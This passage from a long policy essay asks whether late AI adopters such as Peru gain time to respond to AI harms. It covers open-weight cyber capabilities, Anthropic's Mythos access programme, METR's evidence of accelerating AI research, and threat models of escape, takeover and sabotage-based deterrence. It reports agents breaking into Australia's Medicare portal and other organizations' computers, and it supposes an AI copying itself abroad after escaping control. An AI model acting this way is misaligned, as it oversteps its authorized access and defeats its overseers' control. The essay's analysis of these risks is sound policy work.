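These estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the general gap is almost twice what public tests show, though it adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap if they run open models through companies that degrade them. The lag may also be longer for the newest cyber skills. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. British and American government testers later found that Kimi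 K3, a newer Chinese model, outperformed GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Even a year's lag before a developer publishes a model's weights would not stagger access between countries, because people in Norway and Peru can download the weights on the same day.

Restrictions on American services have not kept AI out of the countries concerned either. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* gives Microsoft's estimates of the market share of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in late 2025: 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. The figures for China and Russia are rough. DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions, helped by its free chatbot and by partnerships with companies such as Huawei. Many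 of these people also use DeepSeek's own website or app, which the company could switch off. But the figures suggest that a country without American AI usually gets AI from elsewhere, and in this case the model is one that users can keep.

Open weights could support the argument from uneven adoption for domestic harms, because an open-weight model stays the same until its user replaces it, whereas a closed model may change for all its users on the same day. Peru could choose the exact version that Norway's clinics had already used for three years and whose faults were documented. The model would be old by then, but that might not matter much for writing medical records.

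### Harm that needs no local adoption

Cyberattacks are the best-tested harm in this class. AISI runs models against simulated company networks. An attack on one of these networks involves 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. A full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far but cost only $1.19. When it refused one of AISI's separate, smaller tasks, the testers asked again.

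The simulated networks had no defenders, so a well-run bank would be harder to break into. Still, anyone with $46 and a copy of the model can try, no matter how many people use AI in the target's country. Break-ins can also happen without a criminal attacker, as when OpenAI's agents got into Australia's Medicare portal, which no one at the company intended.

There is less evidence about the other harms in this class. No known outbreak has come from a pathogen designed with AI, but COVID-19 reached almost every country, and an engineered disease could do the same. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could copy itself to computers in countries that had never bought it. And if AI gave one state a large military or economic advantage, other states would lose more power by adopting it late.

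Lead time does not help with any of these harms. Countries have to stop them at the source or defend themselves in time.

### Giving the strongest models to defenders first

Defenders against cyberattacks can use the same AI tools as attackers, and a developer can give defenders access first. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* lists Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan and CrowdStrike among them. This is also a staggered rollout, but the developer chooses the order and tries to put attackers last.

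Most of the early partners were American. The table shows how access outside the United States changed over the following five months. The dates come from Mediafax, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026), Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), and Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

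| Date in 2026 | Access outside the United States |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The British government, through AISI, is the only known holder; the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has an offer but no agreed terms |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organizations, based in more than 15 countries |
| 12 June | The US government bars all foreign nationals from the newer Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5; Anthropic disables both for everyone |
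| 26 June | The US government lets more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the export limits |
| 10 September | ENISA is testing Mythos 5 but has no access to the latest version, Mythos 5.1 |

Anthropic's June announcement did not name the new organizations. Latent Space's *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* (2026) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that they included NATO, members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK.

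Governments and institutions without access had different complaints. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions", as The Indian Express' *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reported. He was thinking of banks that would have to compete with rivals whose software Mythos had already checked. One difficulty in the EU's negotiations was how much Anthropic would be able to see of European systems while the model ran on them, according to Mediafax. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help set the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed", according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story.

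### Does this buy time for everyone?

By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Attackers can no longer use any flaw that is fixed before then. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its programme as a success, but the fixes do help outsiders. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, clinics in Peru get the repair too, even if they never had access to Mythos.

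A repair protects only those who install it, and it can also help an attacker. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A burst of fixes from Glasswing could therefore increase the danger for organizations that are slow to update. Anthropic writes that checking, disclosing and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

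Shared software is also only part of what a country needs to protect. A contractor in Lima may have written the health ministry's appointment system, and none of Glasswing's partners has a reason to examine it. The ministry is safe from new attacks on that system only if

A + F < W

where A is how long the ministry waits for a capable model, F is how long it needs to find and fix its flaws, and W is the time until attackers have a comparable model.

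ENISA waited about five months for access after Mythos first appeared. If attackers get an equivalent open model after six or seven months, as in Epoch's cyber estimate, F is one or two months. If Anthropic's forecast is right, W is 8 to 14 months from April and F is three to nine months. Europe had some help while it waited, since the European Commission had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber by July. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA is now also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A smaller country with less bargaining power could wait much longer.

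Early access isn't secure either. In June the US government cut off every foreign user of two models in a day, and Ya Libnan reports that it kept the power to do so again. Business Standard, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that even AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, though it had tested the first Mythos before its release. Governments that cannot rely on American models may turn to others. An executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that these governments would work with the American ecosystem where they could and build around the rest. Cohere has an interest in this prediction because it wants to sell them an alternative, but DeepSeek's spread lends it some support.

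Whether limited release harms the excluded countries depends on the alternative. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without adequate safeguards, Peru's ministry would have had it at once (A = 0), but so would criminals (W = 0). Limited release is better for Peru than that, even with Peru left out. Including one trustworthy agency in each country would have been better still, because it would have brought A close to zero without changing W. The excluded governments' objection is therefore a good reason to add more defenders to the list, but a poor reason for open release. A longer list gives attackers more places to steal access from, though Anthropic requires new partners to meet its security standards first.

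### Defence without wide adoption

Spillover is a serious objection to the argument from uneven adoption, but a defender can reasonably reply that many of the harms people worry about are domestic. By adopting late, Peru might avoid a Robodebt of its own, a generation of pupils who learn less mathematics, and invented diagnoses in its clinics. That would be a large gain even if Peru remained as exposed to cyberattacks as Norway.

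A country can also lower k without adopting AI widely. Banks can confirm large payments by telephone, and hospitals can keep offline backups. With the figures used earlier, cutting k from a half to a fifth raises the value of waiting from 0 to 4.8, making waiting better than adopting at once.

Where defence does require AI, a few specialists can use it on behalf of everyone else. Peru's government could download an open-weight model and have a small team search the ministry's appointment system for flaws, while schools and clinics carried on without AI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions that Hugging Face's defenders used GLM-5.2, but also includes the counterargument that attackers move faster. An open model would give Peru no head start, since attackers could download it on the same day, but Peru would not have to wait for anyone's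 permission to use it.

Late adopters may have fewer systems to attack, because nobody can hack a paper record from abroad. But a country can be well behind in AI and still run its hospitals on old computers that nobody updates, and such countries often have few security specialists.

The COVID-19 pandemic showed that national defences work better in some countries than in others. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and kept the virus largely out until most adults had been vaccinated in late 2021. Peru imposed one of Latin America's earliest lockdowns in the same month but later recorded the highest COVID-19 death rate in the world. New Zealand is a remote island country with a capable government, whereas many Peruvians had to go out to work every day, and Peru's hospitals had few intensive care beds. New Zealand's defences gave it time, but it depended on other countries to develop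 the vaccines.

National defences would do much less against an AI system that nobody controlled, or against a rival with overwhelming power. An effective response would have to come from the few governments that can act at the source. They can move quickly when one company runs the model. The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed a tip from an Amazon researcher about a way round Fable's safeguards, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 in the afternoon, and the company announced the same day that it was removing both models for all users. Anthropic thought the evidence far too weak to justify this, and acting so quickly can also lead a government into quick mistakes. Still, the enforcement part of R(world) can take less than a day for a closed model if a government able to act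 at the source chooses to do so.

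## Whether harm grows faster than the response

The argument's sixth premise is that governments respond before the harm compounds. Whether they can depends on how the harm grows, and how fast.

### How harm compounds

A harm can *multiply*. If the developer trains each new version of the record-writing program on records the previous version wrote, every invented diagnosis makes further ones more likely. Fraud can also multiply if criminals spend the money they steal on more attacks.

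A harm can become *costly to reverse* even if it does not grow from year to year. Say the faulty program costs Peru 1 a year more than it brings in, and Peru is planning ten years ahead. Going back to handwritten records costs 2 for each year the clinics have used the program, because more of the staff who could do the work have left. After t years, a ban saves 10 − t and costs 2t. After two years it saves 8 and costs 4, so it is well worth imposing. After four years it saves 6 and costs 8, so a sensible ministry would keep the program even if it regretted buying it.

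A harm can also shift power, so that those who should respond no longer can. A company that runs a country's hospitals and tax office can threaten to leave, and a state with a large enough military lead can ignore everyone else's rules. In such cases the response time, R, grows as the harm continues, perhaps without limit.

These processes can work together. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to human extinction or irreversible collapse. A *decisive* catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken institutions for years until a shock causes them to fail. In the paper's example, set in 2040, fabricated evidence, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have already weakened societies. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents,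 markets crash, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into wars.

A decisive catastrophe would give late adopters little or nothing to learn from, because they would have no chance to respond after the first one. An accumulative catastrophe would follow years of smaller harms that they could study. But Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries during those years, and each could persuade observers that the problem was over. The final collapse would also spread through trade and finance, so Peru could be harmed even if its own institutions were working well.

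Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. This only partly answers the objection, because the pandemic reached almost every country and none of them collapsed permanently. Her scenario shows how small harms might add up to a catastrophe, but it gives no reason to think this is likely.

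### Three invented cases

The following examples use invented numbers to illustrate the effect of a late response. In each, the harm doubles every six months once it starts.

| | Lead time (L) | Response time (R) | Size of the harm when the rule takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread | 5 years | 3 years | none yet in the later country |
| Fast spread | 1 year | 3 years | 16 times its starting size |
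| Border-crossing harm | makes no difference | 3 years for the world | 64 times its starting size |

If adoption spreads slowly, Peru's rule takes effect two years before its clinics are as exposed as Norway's were at the start, so it doesn't matter how fast the harm would have grown.

With a fast spread, Peru reaches that exposure after one year, and its rule arrives two years later. Writing d for the doubling time, the harm has by then grown by a factor of

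2^((R − L) / d) = 2^(2 / 0.5) = 16

Norway has no lead time, so the same three-year response leaves it with 64 times the original harm.

A harm that crosses borders starts in both countries at the same time, regardless of what AI Peru has adopted. If the point of no return, T, comes after two years, the governments that could stop the harm at its source would act a year too late.

Changing one number at a time in the fast-spread case shows which of them matters most:

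| Change | Harm when Peru's rule takes effect |
|---|---|
| No change | 16 times |
| The harm is half as large at the start | 8 times the old starting size |
| Lead time doubles to 2 years | 4 times |
| Doubling time doubles to 1 year | 4 times |
| Response time halves to 18 months | 2 times |

Response time, R, matters most here, mainly because it is the longest of the three periods. Shortening R by a year has the same effect as lengthening L by a year, since either divides the harm by four. Reducing the initial harm helps surprisingly little, because a safeguard that halves it gives Peru only six more months, the time the harm takes to double.

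The table uses a fixed R, but people notice a fast-growing harm sooner. Suppose someone notices the harm once it reaches eight times its starting size, and deciding on a rule and enforcing it takes another 18 months. If the harm doubles every six months, R is three years, as before. If it doubles every three months, R falls to 27 months, and the harm reaches 32 times its starting size by the time Peru's rule takes effect, compared with 256 times if R had stayed at three years. If it doubles once a year, R rises to four and a half years, and the harm still reaches 11 times its starting size. Slow growth therefore protects a country less than it seems to, because people also take longer to notice the harm.

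Harm cannot keep doubling indefinitely. If the fault affects 5 per cent of Peru's clinics at first, it affects 80 per cent after four doublings and cannot double again.

### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated this measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Relaying a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

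At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year. Vietnam trails the United States by eight or nine months in the share of people using AI, and in that time the horizon grows about fivefold. Vietnam is therefore learning partly from American experience with systems that have already been replaced.

Most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

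Progress on real work is harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent that manages a week's work about half the time in METR's tests may fail more than half the time at an afternoon's work inside OpenAI. Naam uses data of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the famous forecasts badly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He writes that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predict.

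He seems right about the level, but OpenAI's figures do not show uniformly slow progress. Agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than in March on tasks half as long. At those modest success rates, the length of the tasks agents could complete more than doubled in seven months.

### Is the acceleration feeding on itself?

Progress could become much faster if AI does more of the research that improves AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The strongest evidence that something like it has begun comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, unreleased models and interviews with staff. Anthropic's scores on its own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express'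 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause this. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Capability grows through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

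speed of finding methods = √(labour × computing power)

so labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raises this to perhaps 10 times, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster.

Anthropic's employees estimated their own gain at about 12 times in informal polls. Cotra finds the match striking, while METR considers the polls very weak evidence.

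Whether such a process sustains itself depends on how long each round of improvement takes compared with the last. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes 70 per cent as long as the one before, ten rounds take a little over three years. They take about 43 years if each round instead takes 30 per cent longer than the one before. Cotra writes in the subtitle that a "naive extrapolation" of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. But METR has measured one speed-up, which is consistent with later rounds getting either shorter or longer.

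METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. It also acknowledged that Anthropic's index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real gains, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

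People still direct the work. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. At OpenAI, agents succeed at 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent of those that involve launching one. So although the evidence for acceleration is fairly good, at least at Anthropic, the evidence that it will keep reinforcing itself is much weaker.

### From capability to harm

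None of these rates can simply be put in place of d in Peru's case, because a more capable system does not necessarily do more harm. For a harm that arises from use,

harm per year = number of uses × chance of harm per use × damage each time

Suppose a new version of the record-writing program invents a diagnosis once in 4,000 records, while the old one did so once in 1,000. The harm falls by three-quarters if clinics use the program as much as before, but rises to two and a half times its earlier level if they like the new version enough to use it ten times as often.

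How quickly a harm doubles therefore depends on what it grows with. This table projects recent growth rates over two years, which is how late Peru's rule is in the fast-spread case. The first and last rows use the Microsoft and GitHub figures given earlier.

| If the harm grows in step with | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| the share of the world's people using generative AI | 3.6 years | 1.5 times |
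| the length of task that AI can complete | 3.6 months | 100 times |
| code changes associated with AI agents on GitHub | 2.1 months | about 3,000 times |

The last figure is unrealistic as a forecast, since growth from a tiny base soon slows, but the range is still informative. A harm such as dependence on companion chatbots probably grows with the number of users, and a government that responded two years late would find it about 50% larger. Harm done by autonomous agents might grow faster than any legislature could respond.

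Some harms increase suddenly as models improve. A model that can almost break into a bank does no damage, but a slightly better one may do a lot. Dangerous capabilities can also exist for a while without causing a disaster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a warning gives governments time to act before harm occurs, but a government that waits for victims in another country will not use that time.

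### Could the first country pull away?

An early adopter's lead is itself harmful if it makes that country so strong that others can no longer respond. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the fullest economic account of this concern, though it describes its conclusions as tentative.

Economies have mostly grown exponentially, so a country that starts twice as rich as another and grows at the same rate stays twice as rich. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

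Y(t) = Y(0) / (1 − k × Y(0) × t)

where Y is output and k sets the pace. Take two countries with outputs of 2 and 1, and set k at 0.05. After five years the outputs are 4 and 1.3. After nine they are 20 and 1.8, so the larger economy has gone from twice the size of the smaller one to 11 times. The equation gives infinite output after ten years, which no economy can reach, so it can only describe a period before physical limits take over.

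Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade freely grow as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it cut itself off, the other three-quarters could outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and that a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

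Forethought finds one objection fairly convincing, which is that lagging countries can copy the leader. Rivals can train their models on an American model's answers, take imported robots apart, or learn from an announcement that something is possible. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, since most of the world's factories and workers are there. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

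American policy fits that description poorly. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the industrializing countries left the others behind, and aims for American dominance, partly through technology exports. Exports might make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they also give those countries technology to copy.

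A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that copying would become much harder once AIs did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets well enough to leak them. The commenter concludes that a head start of years would certainly be enough, and that one of months might be. This assumes that a developer can keep its AIs from leaking secrets, which looks optimistic after several companies' agents got into other organizations' computers in the past year. So far, open-weight models have stayed only months behind the best closed ones.

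If the commenter is right, though, a country that adopts late to stay safe may lose its influence over what happens next. Peru is unlikely to lead in AI, so it would depend on the leading country's rivals to object in time.

### Would rivals notice in time?

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines one way nations might respond, a proposal known as mutual assured AI malfunction. Under this proposal, a great power that saw a rival racing to superintelligence would sabotage the rival's data centres, by cyberattack or even with missiles. The threat of sabotage is meant to keep both sides from racing.

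Delaney takes China as the country that is behind and breaks the idea into three claims, each conditional on the ones before:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

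Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent.

Delaney argues that if the takeoff lasts months or years, Chinese intelligence should see American progress accelerating before it is too late. A much faster takeoff may take China by surprise, and in a much slower one the United States may never get far enough ahead to be a threat. A sudden breakthrough could undermine this argument, but Delaney thinks one would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

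The acceleration at Anthropic is a useful test of whether outsiders can see such a change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, points out that someone looking only at released models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The unreleased models made the acceleration clear. METR's report appeared about a year after the faster period began, and only because Anthropic had invited METR in. A foreign intelligence service might have known sooner, but an ordinary ministry would not.

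Noticing is also just the first part of R. Delaney points out that there is no obvious line at which AI research becomes an intolerable threat. The leading country can add computing power a little at a time, so no single step seems worth a war.

Even if this protection worked, only a few nuclear powers could use it, and their response could be worse than the harm. Other countries would have to hope that China and the United States frighten each other into caution without fighting.

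### Calendar lag and catch-up time

A negotiated pause would be a safer way to slow the leaders, but a country will not stop if it expects a rival to overtake it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how long a leader could stop and remain ahead. The paper distinguishes this *catch-up time* from the *calendar lag*, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now.

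In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The follower makes much of its progress by copying the leader, and it has less and less left to copy once the leader stops.

Suppose the leader is 6 points ahead and both countries gain 1 point a month. The follower copies 0.8 of its monthly point and discovers the other 0.2 itself. If the leader stops, the follower's own research continues at 0.2 a month, but the amount it copies shrinks along with the gap. For a follower whose own research runs at a steady speed,

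catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here u is the ratio of copying to own research, which is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Each month the follower closes a share δ = 0.8 / 6 = 0.133 of the gap by copying. The result is about 12 months. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, copying supplies about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

The leader's room for manoeuvre shrinks if both countries pause together, because each keeps adding computer chips. A follower that broke the agreement later on could advance faster:

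| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. Gan also assumes that neither country will spend more on inspections than it gains from the pause. In his example, the agreement can hold for about 19 months, or almost 32 if inspections cost half as much.

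Gan takes the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both figures are judgements rather than measurements. The result also depends on who the rival is. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

Peru's case is similar. It is at most a little over three years behind Norway in AI use, but it would need seven to nine years to reach Norway's early 2026 level. The cause is different, since Peru is behind mainly because use there grows slowly. In both cases, the calendar lag understates how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level.

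### What each side would predict for Peru

Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff would say that Peru shouldn't count on its late start to give it time to respond. In the AI Futures scenario that Gan uses, AI goes from automating the engineering work of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months, which is less time than New York needed to pass and apply its AI law. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half takes 3, so a country that stayed six months behind would be less than halfway when the leader finished. Even if Peru's clinics were still writing records by hand, they would face cyberattacks by far more capable AI systems, and Peru's government would have little influence over the countries that owned those systems.

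People who expect AI to spread slowly, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, would predict that Peru's hospitals and ministries will take many years to depend on it, however quickly the models improve. Peru would then have time to study Norway's mistakes and provide for its own auditors in the contract. The main danger to Peru would be a harm that grew too slowly for anyone to notice or trace to its cause.

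The two sides disagree partly about whether better AI removes the obstacles to its own adoption, for example by digitizing a hospital's paper files and retraining its staff. OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt that this will happen very soon. The company has the skills and a strong incentive to use agents well, yet its agents still need people for much of the work.

Each side could also be right about a different harm. Models might improve as quickly as Cotra fears while hospitals change as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Peru would then have years to keep invented diagnoses out of its clinics, but perhaps only months to protect their computers from attackers abroad.
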